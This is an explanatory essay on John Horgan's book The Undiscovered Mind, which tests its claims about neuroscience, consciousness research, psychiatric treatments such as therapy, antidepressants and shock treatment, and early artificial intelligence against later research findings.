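# John Horgan's The Undiscovered Mind (1999): neuroscience, psychiatry and artificial intelligence

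## The book's aim and its case against neuroscience

*The Undiscovered Mind: How the Human Brain Defies Replication, Medication, and Explanation* (1999), by the American science journalist John Horgan, critically surveys the fields that study, treat or imitate the mind, including neuroscience, psychology, psychiatry, behavioral genetics and artificial intelligence. Horgan calls these fields "mind-science".

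According to his website, Horgan has degrees in English and journalism but no scientific training, and was a staff writer at *Scientific American* from 1986 until 1997, when the magazine fired him in a dispute over his first book, the bestseller *The End of Science* (1996). In it he argued that pure science had reached diminishing returns. Physicists, cosmologists and biologists would keep refining and applying what they knew, but they might never again find anything as deep as quantum mechanics or natural selection. The physicist Philip Anderson coined the word "Horganism" to mean excessive pessimism of this kind.

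Horgan had made a different argument about the mind, that its complexity might defeat the people studying it. Neuroscientists objected that their science was only beginning, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Undiscovered Mind*. Salon's *The mysterious mind* traces Horgan's second book to a "tongue-lashing" from one leading neuroscientist. In that book, Horgan took up the more reasonable form of the complaint, that research on the mind had more revolutionary potential than any other science and he had covered it too thinly.

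In his introduction, Horgan lists the three efforts he will examine: to explain the mind's properties, including consciousness; to treat mental illness, with drugs or otherwise; and to replicate the mind's properties in machines. He finds little progress in any of them, "especially compared with the extravagant claims" of their promoters. That comparison calls for caution, because a field can fall far short of its publicity and still make progress.

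### Two versions of the explanatory gap

The first chapter is about neuroscience, the field that seemed to Horgan most likely to succeed. The chapter's central idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Levine's 1983 paper "Materialism and Qualia: The Explanatory Gap". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Levine compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibers. Once we understand how moving molecules do everything that heat does, there is nothing left to explain about heat. But even if we knew exactly how the nerve fibers detect an injury and make the body pull away, we still couldn't explain why their firing hurts. Levine concluded that the physical explanation of pain leaves out the feeling, but he did not infer that pain is non-physical.

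In *The Undiscovered Mind*, Horgan notes that Levine was mainly concerned with consciousness, but he extends Levine's term "explanatory gap" to cover perception, memory, reasoning, emotion and behavior as well. His opening example is about behavior. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates, awaiting execution, mocks the idea that bones and muscles explain why he is sitting in prison. He says the true cause is that Athens condemned him and he thought it right to stay.

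The widening makes the charge against neuroscience much bigger, but it combines three different problems. An animal remembers by taking in information, keeping it and using it later. If researchers could say which cells keep the information, how those cells change and how other cells draw on them, nothing about how it is kept would be left to explain. More experiments may supply whatever is missing from that account. Levine argues that no further detail about the mechanism would explain why pain hurts. Unfinished work on memory is therefore weak evidence for Levine's gap, and the gap is no reason to expect that work to stall. Socrates' complaint is different again. He wants a reason for what he does, and a perfect account of his leg muscles would be the wrong sort of answer even if he felt nothing at all.

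### Findings without a framework

Horgan reports that membership of the Society for Neuroscience rose from 500 in 1970 to over 25,000 in 1998. When he asked Gerald Fischbach, a former president of the society and head of neuroscience at Harvard, to name the field's most important accomplishment, Fischbach said that no one finding or set of findings could be singled out. He was struck instead by how many there were. Researchers had once believed that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that controls muscles, had a single receptor, but they had now identified at least ten. For another messenger, GABA, they had found at least fifteen. But nobody had fitted the discoveries together, and Fischbach said, "We're not close to having a unified view of human mental life."

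Horgan measures neuroscience against reductionism, which explains a complex thing by its simpler parts and the laws that govern them. Newton brought falling objects, tides and planets under one force, and molecular biologists found one genetic code in all organisms. Horgan describes neuroscience as "anti-progress" because neuroscientists kept uncovering more complexity, and the more they learned, the harder it became to imagine how anyone could organize their findings.

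The word is stronger than the evidence supports. A science can also produce a growing catalogue before somebody finds the pattern in it, as particle physics did in the 1950s, before Murray Gell-Mann sorted its particles into families. Horgan (2001), in *The Future of Mind-Science*, the book's closing chapter, concedes the precedent but calls particle physics a "ten-piece jigsaw puzzle" compared with the brain.

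Horgan uses his best example of a real discovery to show the trouble it brought as well. In 1958, at Johns Hopkins, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel placed an electrode in the visual cortex of a cat and projected spots of light and dark onto its retina. A monitor clicked whenever the neuron at the electrode fired. The results were inconclusive until a slide jammed. As they eased it back into its slot, the monitor went off "like a machine gun" because the neuron was responding to the edge of the slide as it crossed the cat's field of view. They later found neurons that respond only to lines at a particular angle, and this angle rotated steadily as the electrode moved through the cortex. They shared in a Nobel prize in 1981.

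The work belongs to a long series of findings that different parts of the brain do different jobs. In the 1950s many scientists thought memory was a single function spread over the whole brain, partly because Karl Lashley's rats could still run mazes after he had damaged their brains. Lashley had overlooked that a rat with no visual memory of a maze can find its way by smell or touch. By the 1990s researchers distinguished conscious from unconscious memory, short-term from long-term, and memory for skills from memory for events, with different regions underlying them. Brain scanners sped up this division of the brain by function. Rodolfo Llinás of New York University told Horgan that pointing to a bright spot on a scan and declaring it the seat of some disorder was "phrenology", the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

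If separate brain structures process the form, color and movement of a bouncing red ball, something must combine these features into one perception. "Where it's assembled, and how, we have no idea," Hubel wrote. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Horgan renames it the Humpty Dumpty dilemma and extends it to every field that divides the mind into modules, instincts or computational devices. He argues that researchers in these fields cannot explain how the parts work together.

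Here too Horgan turns a narrow problem into a wide one. Hubel's question is specific, and an experiment could in principle answer it for the red ball without a theory of the whole mind. Horgan's case is stronger when he quotes neuroscientists themselves. Asked about the official designation of the 1990s as the "Decade of the Brain", Wiesel called the idea "foolish" and said that the job needed at least a century, perhaps a millennium. He added that researchers did not yet understand how a tiny laboratory worm works. Such an admission from one of the field's own prize-winners is hard to dismiss, but Wiesel was describing an early stage of research and gave no sign of thinking that it had an end point.

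### The visit to Goldman-Rakic

Patricia Goldman-Rakic of Yale was trying to fit neuroscience's separate findings together. She recorded activity in the frontal cortex of macaque monkeys to study working memory, which briefly holds the information a person needs to follow a conversation or do mental arithmetic. Horgan thought nobody was better placed to close the explanatory gap, but says he never felt the gap more vividly than in her laboratory.

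In the experiment she showed him, a monkey sits facing a screen with its head fixed in a steel frame, while a sensor tracks its eyes and electrodes record the firing of single neurons. The monkey has learned to look at the center of the screen. A light flashes briefly at an edge or corner, and the monkey must keep looking at the center for a few seconds after the light has gone, then look at the place where it was. Nothing on the screen marks the spot during the wait, so the monkey has to remember the location.

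Some neurons began to fire when the light appeared and kept firing after it vanished. Hubel and Wiesel's cells had responded to something in front of the animal's eyes, but these stayed active without an outside stimulus. Goldman-Rakic took this activity to be the animal's internal representation of the missing light and called it "the neurophysiology of cognition."

Horgan told the neuroscientist he was interviewing that neuroscience was the hardest subject he had ever covered, harder than particle physics. He could not get from firing rates to "big concepts like memory and cognition and free will", and he said philosophers called this problem the explanatory gap. "I think it's in your head that there's an explanatory gap," she replied. She admitted that the moment-to-moment changes in the cells were "certainly not worked out", and that she might never explain what makes one person differ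 from another, but she maintained that the field was on the road to understanding human cognition.

Jacques Guy, a former artificial intelligence researcher who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, ridiculed this scene. He suggested that Horgan had either understood nothing or was pretending to have missed a point that did not suit him, and that readers would learn about Goldman-Rakic's cashmere sweater and "nothing substantial of her work". The last charge is unfair, since Horgan describes the task and the recordings well enough for a reader to judge them. But Guy was right that a journalist's bafflement is poor evidence about a science. To support his own reaction, Horgan cites a colleague at *Scientific American*, Timothy Beardsley, who had struggled to write an article on the same research, and a reader's letter complaining that such work shows only where things happen in the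 brain and never how.

That complaint fits many brain scans better than it fits these neurons. Continued firing is at least a candidate for how the brain holds a location for a few seconds. Further recordings can address questions it leaves open, such as what keeps the cells firing and how the signal reaches the muscles that move the eyes. Goldman-Rakic therefore had the stronger argument about memory. But the experiment does not address free will, which Horgan had put on the same list. It also does not explain what remembering the light is like for the monkey, if it is like anything, so it does not narrow Levine's gap.

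### Little theories and variable brains

Joseph LeDoux of New York University proposed a more modest goal for neuroscience. He had trained rats to associate a tone with an electric shock, so that they froze when they heard it. Damage to the lateral nucleus, a tiny part of the amygdala, stopped them from learning to freeze but left their other abilities intact. LeDoux agreed with Horgan that the field had not yet had its "Darwin, Einstein or Newton", but he doubted that it needed one. "Maybe what we need most are lots of little theories," he wrote, such as an account of anxiety without a theory of mental illness, or of fear without a theory of emotion.

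By that standard, Horgan's own chapter contains some successes. Eric Kandel of Columbia University studied a sea snail that pulls back when a jet of water hits it. If the jet comes repeatedly without harm, the snail learns to ignore it, and the neurons controlling the reflex release less of their chemical messenger. If shocks accompany the jet, the snail learns to withdraw at the slightest touch, and the neurons release more. This work found and tested a mechanism for a simple kind of learning. Kandel also called memory "far from solved" and said that nobody knew how the regions of the brain share the work of storing and recalling it. "Unfinished science" describes this mix of results and open questions better than "anti-progress" does.

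Horgan answers that even little theories may be out of reach, because brains differ so much. His leading case is Phineas Gage, a twenty-five-year-old railroad foreman. In Vermont in 1848, an explosion drove an iron bar more than a yard long through his cheek and out of the top of his head. Gage stayed lucid, and for decades scholars cited him as proof that the brain works as an undivided whole. Then John Harlow, a doctor who had followed the case, reported that the once responsible Gage had become fitful and profane, and Gage became evidence for the opposite view. The left hemisphere normally controls speech, but J.W., a later patient left mute by an operation on that side, learned to speak with his right hemisphere thirteen years afterwards. Alex, a British boy mute from birth, had his left hemisphere removed at eight, began talking ten months later and spoke fluently at sixteen. If identical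 damage can have different effects, Horgan argues, mind-scientists cannot count on repeating each other's results.

This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from single patients, as much of the early science of brain damage did. It is weaker against LeDoux's work, because the fear circuit he describes has changed so little during evolution that rats and humans share it. Alex's recovery is itself a kind of general lesson about how far a young brain can reorganize.

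### The chapter on consciousness

Horgan discusses consciousness itself in the book's eighth chapter, which he built around a 1994 conference in Tucson, Arizona. In *Flashback*, an abridged version, Horgan (2016) ranks the neuroscientist Christof Koch first among the contenders there. Koch and Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, proposed to look for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness, and suspected that neurons firing together about forty times a second might bind a perception into one. Koch conceded that the evidence was thin and that the clearest of it came from anesthetized cats. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that such theories could at best explain functions such as attention and memory, but not why experience accompanies them, which he called "the hard problem". Horgan blurs this distinction in his first chapter. Chalmers suggested that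 information is a basic feature of the world with a subjective side, which led him to allow that a thermostat might be slightly conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose looked for an explanation in quantum effects in tiny protein tubes inside cells. According to Koch, that school reasoned that quantum mechanics and consciousness must be related because both are mysterious.

Horgan sides with the neural approach and grants that it might one day isolate the brain events that are necessary and sufficient for human consciousness, but he thinks the debate would continue even then. Nobody has access to anyone else's consciousness, which he calls the solipsism problem, so no experiment could settle whether a computer that can converse is conscious. He also suspects that people like Chalmers and Penrose want a revelation that would dispel the mystery, not just an explanation. The solipsism argument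 is better than the one from neuroscience's accumulated findings because it would hold however well neuroscience was doing. But it can prove too much, since people infer every day that others are conscious from their behavior and likeness to themselves, and that inference becomes shaky mainly for things very unlike us.

### "Anti-progress" after 1999

At a conference in Bremen in 1998, Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Both men later forgot the exact terms, which New Scientist (2018) recovered from a taped interview. The signature had to be "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties". In June 2023, on a stage in New York, Koch conceded, handed over the wine and renewed the bet for 2048. Horgan, who covered the evening in Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about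 Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*, found the field "more fractious and chaotic than ever".

The bet's outcome favors Horgan, and more strongly than it might seem, because the bet was on the easier question. Chalmers pointed out to *New Scientist* that finding brain activity that accompanies an experience does not yet explain the experience. But the bet's terms described a particular 1990s idea, special neurons with special properties, and Koch had already moved on to theories about whole networks.

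On the same evening, researchers presented the first results from a test of two such theories. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the full results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a network acts on itself as a whole, and its supporters place consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory identifies it with the broadcasting of information across the brain, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a leading role. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams did the experiments.

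The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while watching for occasional targets. Functional MRI recorded brain activity in 120 of them, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, recorded it in 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
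|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what the person sees? | Chiefly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex | Both areas distinguished faces from objects; the prefrontal cortex mostly failed to register which way a face was turned |
| How does the experience last? | Steady activity at the back | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it goes | Activity at the back lasted as long as the image; the second burst was generally absent |
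| Which areas synchronize? | Visual areas at the back, with each other, throughout | Visual areas with the prefrontal cortex | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between frontal and early visual areas |

Each theory thus got something right and failed on a point that its supporters had called important. The missing second burst is especially awkward for workspace theory. As *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) observes, the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared, so insensitive instruments do not explain its absence. The experiment refuted neither theory, because it tested where each is supposed to operate in the brain and not its mathematical or computational core, so supporters can keep the core and propose a different location.

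Since then, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have set out plans to repeat the contest in monkeys and mice. Others question the contest itself. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both worked on the 2025 study, describe an "impasse" in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) and blame it on the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. In October 2026 the neuroscientists Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale argued in the journal *Neuron* that grand theories of consciousness are too flexible to be disproved. According to Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, they credit the field's real gains to careful experiments on limited questions.

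Owen supplied one of those himself. Twenty years earlier, his team had asked a patient in a vegetative state, who showed no outward sign of awareness, to imagine playing tennis while she lay in a scanner. Her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did, and some later patients could answer yes-or-no questions the same way. This is LeDoux's modest program applied to consciousness. It also makes the solipsism problem somewhat less serious, since doctors now have reason to think some silent patients are aware, even without a theory of what awareness is.

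Horgan's charge of "anti-progress" has held up less well outside the study of consciousness. In 2025 a large collaboration published a map of part of a mouse's visual cortex, the kind of tissue that Hubel and Wiesel had explored one cell at a time. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos and other images, then reconstructed the same tissue with an electron microscope. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Because the two records cover the same cells, researchers could study how a neuron's activity relates to its connections. A companion paper, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, reports that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both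 within and between areas.

The map covers about a cubic millimeter of one mouse's brain, and nobody has used it to show where the brain combines the color, shape and motion of a bouncing red ball. Still, it counts against Horgan's claim that each addition to the data made an organizing principle harder to imagine, because researchers found a small one by collecting far more data than anyone had in 1999.

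## Psychiatry: talk therapy, drugs and shock treatment

Doctors often find a treatment that works before anyone can explain why, so psychiatry could have succeeded even if neuroscience had explained nothing. In *The Undiscovered Mind*, Horgan argues that psychiatry has mostly failed too. His first piece of evidence is the persistence of psychoanalysis, Sigmund Freud's theory that unconscious conflicts cause mental illness and that talking can bring them to light.

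### Why Freud survives

Horgan agrees with critics that Freud never produced rigorous evidence for ideas such as the Oedipus complex, or proof that psychoanalysis helps patients. Yet prominent scientists, including Eric Kandel and Christof Koch, still cite Freud with approval. In *Why Freud Still Isn't Dead*, Horgan (2024) repeats the explanation he first gave in 1996, that "old paradigms die only when better paradigms replace them." He thinks nobody has found a theory of the mind, or a therapy, strong enough to make psychoanalysis obsolete. He wanted to call *The Undiscovered Mind* *Why Freud Isn't Dead*, but his publisher insisted that Freud was dead.

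The literary critic Frederick Crews, whom Horgan profiles, compared psychoanalysis to a cult and speculated that the scientists were loyal to it because their own analysts had brainwashed them. The psychiatrist Nathaniel Lehrman, in *Review of John Horgan's "The Undiscovered Mind"*, replies that people naturally feel loyal to a method they believe helped them.

Horgan infers from Freud's survival that Freud's rivals are weak, an inference Jacques Guy called "humbug" in Times Higher Education. But Horgan also credits Freud's survival to his gifts as a writer, and concedes that people might still turn to Freud even if psychiatric drugs worked as well as their promoters say. If so, Freud's survival is poor evidence about the drugs, and we need studies of what happens to patients instead.

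### The Dodo hypothesis

Horgan's main claim about talk therapy is the Dodo hypothesis, that all forms of it work about equally well. The name comes from *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Dodo declares after a race that everybody has won and all must have prizes. Rosenzweig used the line as the motto of *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy* (1936). He reasoned that if therapists with contradictory theories can all point to cures, the cures do not prove any of the theories. He suggested that the therapies may share something their practitioners overlook, such as the therapist's personality or a consistent set of ideas around which patients can reorganize their lives.

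But Rosenzweig only assumed that all therapies are equal, "for purposes of exposition". He added that the assumption was "not well-founded", because some treatments probably suit some cases better than others.

The evidence came later. In 1975 Lester Luborsky and two colleagues reviewed about 40 controlled studies, counted which treatment did better in each comparison, and found mostly ties. Smith and Glass (1977) objected in *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies* that such a count is too weak to answer many important questions and favors large studies. They instead measured how much patients improved. For each result, they took the difference between the average scores of the treated and control groups and divided it by the control group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its members' scores vary. This number, called an effect size, lets researchers combine studies that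 used different questionnaires.

The 833 effect sizes from 375 studies averaged 0.68. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical client ended up better off than 75% of the people in the control groups. Behavioral therapies, which try to change a patient's reactions directly, averaged about 0.8 and the others about 0.6. But researchers had tended to test the behavioral therapies sooner after treatment and with more subjective measures. In the roughly 50 studies that compared both kinds under the same conditions, the gap shrank to 0.07. The number of hours of therapy made almost no difference.

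The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), a US government agency, ran a stricter test in the 1980s. Its researchers randomly assigned 250 depressed outpatients to 16 weeks of cognitive behavior therapy, which trains patients to correct distorted thinking; interpersonal therapy, which focuses on their relationships; the antidepressant imipramine; or a placebo. Patients on either pill also had regular supportive meetings with a psychiatrist. The two therapies did about equally well. No treatment clearly beat the placebo among the less depressed patients, but among the severely depressed imipramine did, as did interpersonal therapy to a lesser degree.

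These results support the Dodo hypothesis fairly well. A later review by Luborsky and others, *The Dodo bird verdict is alive and well*, covers 17 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) and gives an average difference of only 0.20 between active treatments. Correcting for researchers' loyalty to their favorite therapy tends to make the difference even smaller. Horgan goes further and suggests that the therapies are equal because they all work through the placebo effect, the improvement that comes from receiving a treatment and expecting it to help. But equal results don't establish this, because a good relationship with a therapist may be an active ingredient in every therapy. Smith and Glass's comparisons with untreated people cannot separate the effect of this relationship from that of expectation.

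Lehrman objects that an average can also conceal two opposite effects. If a therapy helps half of its patients and harms the other half, researchers may find no effect. This is possible, and it would apply to drugs too, but treated patients' results should then vary more than those of the controls. Lehrman offers no evidence that they do, and his objection cannot explain an average that is clearly positive.

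More recent work supports therapy but does not settle why it works. Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025), combined 375 trials of cognitive behavior therapy. They found very large effects for specific phobias and post-traumatic stress, large ones for depression and several anxiety disorders, and small ones for psychotic and bipolar disorders. They call the therapy "probably effective" for most of these conditions, but the size of the benefit depended on what the control group received. Because they compared the therapy with controls and not with other therapies, their results do not test the Dodo hypothesis. The differences between disorders support Rosenzweig's caution that the kind of case matters.

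### Prozac against the placebo

Prozac went on sale in the United States in the late 1980s. It was the first of the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), drugs that keep the chemical messenger serotonin active for longer between nerve cells. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer made it famous in *Listening to Prozac* (1993), which described patients whose whole personalities seemed to change. According to Salon, Horgan compares Kramer's method with Freud's, since both built a theory on striking case histories and paid less attention to patients who did badly. A review of Kramer's book in The New York Review of Books said that no more than 10% of patients changed in this way. It also reported that Prozac had fewer side effects than older antidepressants but relieved depression no more often.

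In *Placebo Nation*, a newspaper column published shortly before the book, Horgan cites a US government report that reached the same conclusion about SSRIs as a class. According to the report, about 50% of severely depressed patients improved on an antidepressant and 32% on a placebo. So for every 100 patients who take the drug, about 18 improve who would not have on a placebo.

Horgan doubts even this advantage, citing an argument by the psychologists Seymour Fisher and Roger Greenberg. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor researchers are supposed to know who is getting the drug. But antidepressants cause side effects such as a dry mouth, and patients who notice them conclude that they are on the real drug. They then expect to get better, and this expectation helps them and accounts for part of the drug's advantage over the placebo. The psychiatrist Walter Brown proposed that doctors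 openly prescribe placebos first for mild or moderate depression.

The weakness in the trials is real, but it does not prove that expectation explains the whole gap of 18 patients. Horgan also attributes nearly all improvement on a placebo to belief, though he writes elsewhere in the same column that as many as half of depressed people improve without any treatment. Some of the placebo group would therefore have improved anyway.

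One psychiatrist who reviewed the book noted that Frederic Quitkin and colleagues' rebuttal of the argument, along with a wider debate about placebo trials, had appeared too late for Horgan to consider. The reviewer thought readers would be unlikely to keep taking medication, and would not recommend the book to patients because of its "negative placebo value". The remark was a joke, but if Horgan is right that much of the healing comes from hope, a discouraging book could make treatment less effective.

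*Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (2026) tests part of the argument by comparing trials in which patients knew they were taking an antidepressant with trials that tried to hide it. According to National Elf Service's *In the Land of the Unblind*, patients who knew did slightly better, but the difference was too small to matter clinically. This suggests that certainty about taking the drug adds little. But the comparison doesn't settle the question, because if most patients in the "blind" trials had already guessed, as Greenberg claims, telling patients openly would not have changed much.

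### How much antidepressants help

*Efficacy and dose–response relationships of antidepressants* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) pooled 602 trials with 135,180 participants and found that every antidepressant examined beat the placebo. The weakest, reboxetine, multiplied the odds of success by 1.34. The strongest, toludesvenlafaxine, multiplied them by 4.52, with a wide margin of error. If 32% of patients improve on a placebo, as in Horgan's column, these ratios would raise the share to about 39% and 68%. The 50% that Horgan used in 1999 to cast doubt on antidepressants corresponds to a ratio of about 2.1, well within the current range.

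The usual estimate of antidepressants' effect size in adults is about 0.3, which means the average patient on the drug does better than 62% of those on the placebo. Researchers disagree about whether such a small difference matters. *Effectiveness of Psychological Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression in Adults* cites two proposed thresholds for a benefit that patients would notice, 0.24 and 0.5. Antidepressants exceed only the first. So does psychotherapy for patients whom earlier treatments had failed, though its effect size of 0.49 in the same review is just below the second. Wadoo, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Are antidepressants held to a different standard?*, point out that several widely used drugs in general medicine have effects in the same range, and that a small improvement can still matter to someone with a long illness.

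The evidence on Prozac is less certain for young people. *A Re‐Appraisal of Three Network Meta‐Analyses to Explain the Discrepancy in Findings* compares three analyses of largely overlapping evidence. Two estimated the drug's advantage over placebo at 0.51 standard deviations, with very low confidence, and the third estimated it at 0.20, with moderate confidence. At the lower estimate, the average treated child would do better than 58% of those on placebo.

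The larger figures for talk therapy do not show that it works better than drugs, because the two kinds of trial use different control groups. *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments* reports that in trials with young people, those on placebo pills improved by 1.9 standard deviations, while the control groups in therapy trials improved by only 0.6. A drug must therefore produce a much larger total improvement than therapy to show the same advantage over its control group.

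*Psychotherapy, Antidepressants, and Combined Treatment for Depression* (Miguel, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs and therapy in one analysis of 94 trials, which measured how well 23,874 depressed adults coped with work, family and social life. It found no clear difference between the two after about 12 weeks, much as Horgan had claimed. But each beat the control conditions, and patients who received both did best, with an effect size of 0.75 against placebo. On that estimate, the average patient on the combination did better than 77% of the placebo group.

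Horgan has become more critical since 1999. In Scientific American's *Why Buddha Isn't Dead* he writes that he "probably wasn't critical enough" in the book, and by 2024 he thought that psychiatric drugs might do more harm than good over the long run, which short trials cannot rule out. Scimex's *Slowly coming off antidepressants with support could reduce depression relapse* describes an analysis of 76 trials with more than 17,000 adults. Patients who reduced their dose over more than four weeks, with psychological support, relapsed about as often as those who stayed on the drug. This approach could prevent one relapse for every five people who use it instead of stopping quickly.

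### Shock treatment

Electroconvulsive therapy, or shock treatment, uses an electric current to cause a seizure in an anesthetized patient. Doctors give it mainly for severe depression, often after drugs have failed. Horgan visited the psychologist Harold Sackeim's clinic in New York and was impressed, but he reports that fewer than eight in 100 typical patients got well and stayed well without further treatment.

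That figure depends on both whether the treatment works and whether its benefit lasts. The evidence that shock treatment works is some of the best in psychiatry. *Electroconvulsive Therapy*, a chapter by Sackeim, Devanand and Nobler that Horgan cites, reviews British trials in which some patients received only the anesthetic. In all but one, the real treatment did better. Sackeim's group then ran a trial in which every patient had a full seizure and only the strength of the current and the position of the electrodes varied. Response rates ranged from 17% to 65%. Fisher and Greenberg's objection hardly applies here, because all the patients went through outwardly the same procedure and could not easily tell which version they had received.

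Horgan is right that the benefit often fades. Sackeim and colleagues report high relapse rates in the first six months without follow-up treatment, and in recent studies many patients relapsed even on antidepressants. They also note that shock treatment is the only physical treatment in psychiatry that doctors usually stop as soon as it has worked. So the figure of eight in 100 partly measures what happens when treatment ends, and patients with high blood pressure would also do badly if their treatment stopped as soon as it worked.

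Shock treatment has kept its reputation for working in the short term. *Relative effectiveness of antidepressant treatments in treatment-resistant depression* compared 25 treatments across 67 trials and found that shock treatment had the highest odds of a response, almost 13 times those of placebo. But the true ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 41, and the estimate is indirect because none of the trials compared shock treatment with a placebo.

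### Schizophrenia and the twins

According to a leading textbook that Horgan cites, 20 to 30 percent of schizophrenia patients taking medication lead relatively normal lives, another 20 to 30 percent continue to have moderate symptoms, and 40 to 60 percent remain significantly impaired for life. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show how much the drugs help. Lehrman cites a report that 30 percent of patients recovered fully without drugs and 60 to 70 percent could support themselves, and concludes that drugs make things worse. That conclusion does not follow, because patients who manage without medication may have been less ill from the start.

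Horgan describes a 1990 NIMH study to show how little brain research had helped. Researchers scanned the brains of 15 people with schizophrenia and their identical twins, who did not have it. In 14 of the 15 pairs, the ill twin had larger ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the center of the brain. The institute's director, Lewis Judd, called this "irrefutable evidence that schizophrenia is a brain disorder."

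The design was clever because brains vary a great deal from person to person. Identical twins share their genes and usually their upbringing, so each healthy twin showed roughly what the other's brain might have looked like without the illness. Judd described the strong association as if it were a cause, but the researchers scanned the twins only after one of them had fallen ill. The scans therefore could not show whether large ventricles had helped to cause the schizophrenia, or whether the illness or the drugs had enlarged them. To find out, researchers would need scans from before the first symptoms and from patients who had never taken the drugs. Later studies also found that many healthy people have large ventricles and many people with schizophrenia do not, so doctors could not use ventricle size for diagnosis.

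In a later Scientific American article, *Why Freud Still Isn't Dead*, Horgan quotes the psychologist Matthew Kurtz's conclusion in 2016 that outcomes in schizophrenia had hardly changed in a century. In September 2024 US regulators approved a drug that takes a new approach, xanomeline-trospium, sold as Cobenfy. It activates certain receptors for the chemical messenger acetylcholine, whereas earlier antipsychotics all act on receptors for another messenger, dopamine. In a five-week trial with 252 patients, which Inder Kaul and colleagues published in *The Lancet*, symptom scores fell by 21.2 points on the drug and 11.6 on placebo, on a scale from 30 to 210. The effect size was 0.61, so the average patient on the drug did better than about 73% of those on placebo.

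Gerald Fischbach cited acetylcholine's many receptors as an example of discoveries that nobody had fitted together. They proved useful without a unified theory of the mind, because the schizophrenia drug xanomeline-trospium works by activating some of them. But in a 2025 trial, patients who added the drug to their existing antipsychotic did not improve significantly more than those who added a placebo.

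## Artificial intelligence: the doubts of 1999 and what followed

The seventh chapter of *The Undiscovered Mind*, "Artificial Common Sense", is about attempts to build a mind. Horgan had once expected them to succeed. In 1984, as an editor at the technology magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he worked on an article in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that artificial intelligence would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. Enthusiasm and funding for the field declined soon afterward. In a December 2020 column for *Scientific American*, "Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?", Horgan recalls that he tracked Hayes-Roth down in 1998, while researching the book, and asked him how the predictions had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed and said, "You've got a mean streak."

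### Simon and Newell's predictions

The field had a history of overconfident forecasts. In 1958 two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, published a paper predicting that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, according to the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*. They also predicted that within the same decade a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

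Simon's chess prediction took 39 years to come true instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year earlier, another program had settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Horgan credits Simon with foresight, especially about the growing role of programs in psychology. This is generous, because Simon had originally predicted that psychological theories would normally take the form of programs. He foresaw the direction of progress but badly underestimated how long it would take. A missed deadline shows that the forecaster was overconfident, but as the chess example shows, it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone will eventually succeed.

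### Chess without common sense

Few people saw the way Deep Blue won as intelligent. According to the Science History Institute, its builders gave it a guide to opening moves and a system for rating moves that drew on an expert player's knowledge. It then simulated millions of possible plays every second and picked the one with the best outcome. The institute compares this "brute force" to guessing a neighbor's four-digit passcode by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on, whereas a person might start with the neighbor's year of birth or house number.

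The person's shortcut is a small piece of common sense, the everyday knowledge and judgment people use effortlessly. Deep Blue had none, and its skill was useless for anything but chess. Hayes-Roth told Horgan that engineers cannot easily adapt such specialized algorithms to other uses, whereas evolution and learning have equipped people to deal with dozens of variables at once. After the match, according to American Heritage, most people concluded only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations. Some insiders were just as unimpressed with the field as a whole. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying in the 1990s that it had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

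The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking the forecasts since the 1960s. He argued that people rely on practical skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as the explicit rules that programs of the time required. Horgan takes up these doubts and treats the failure of artificial intelligence as part of a larger failure to understand the mind, on the view that engineers could not build a mind when nobody knew how one works.

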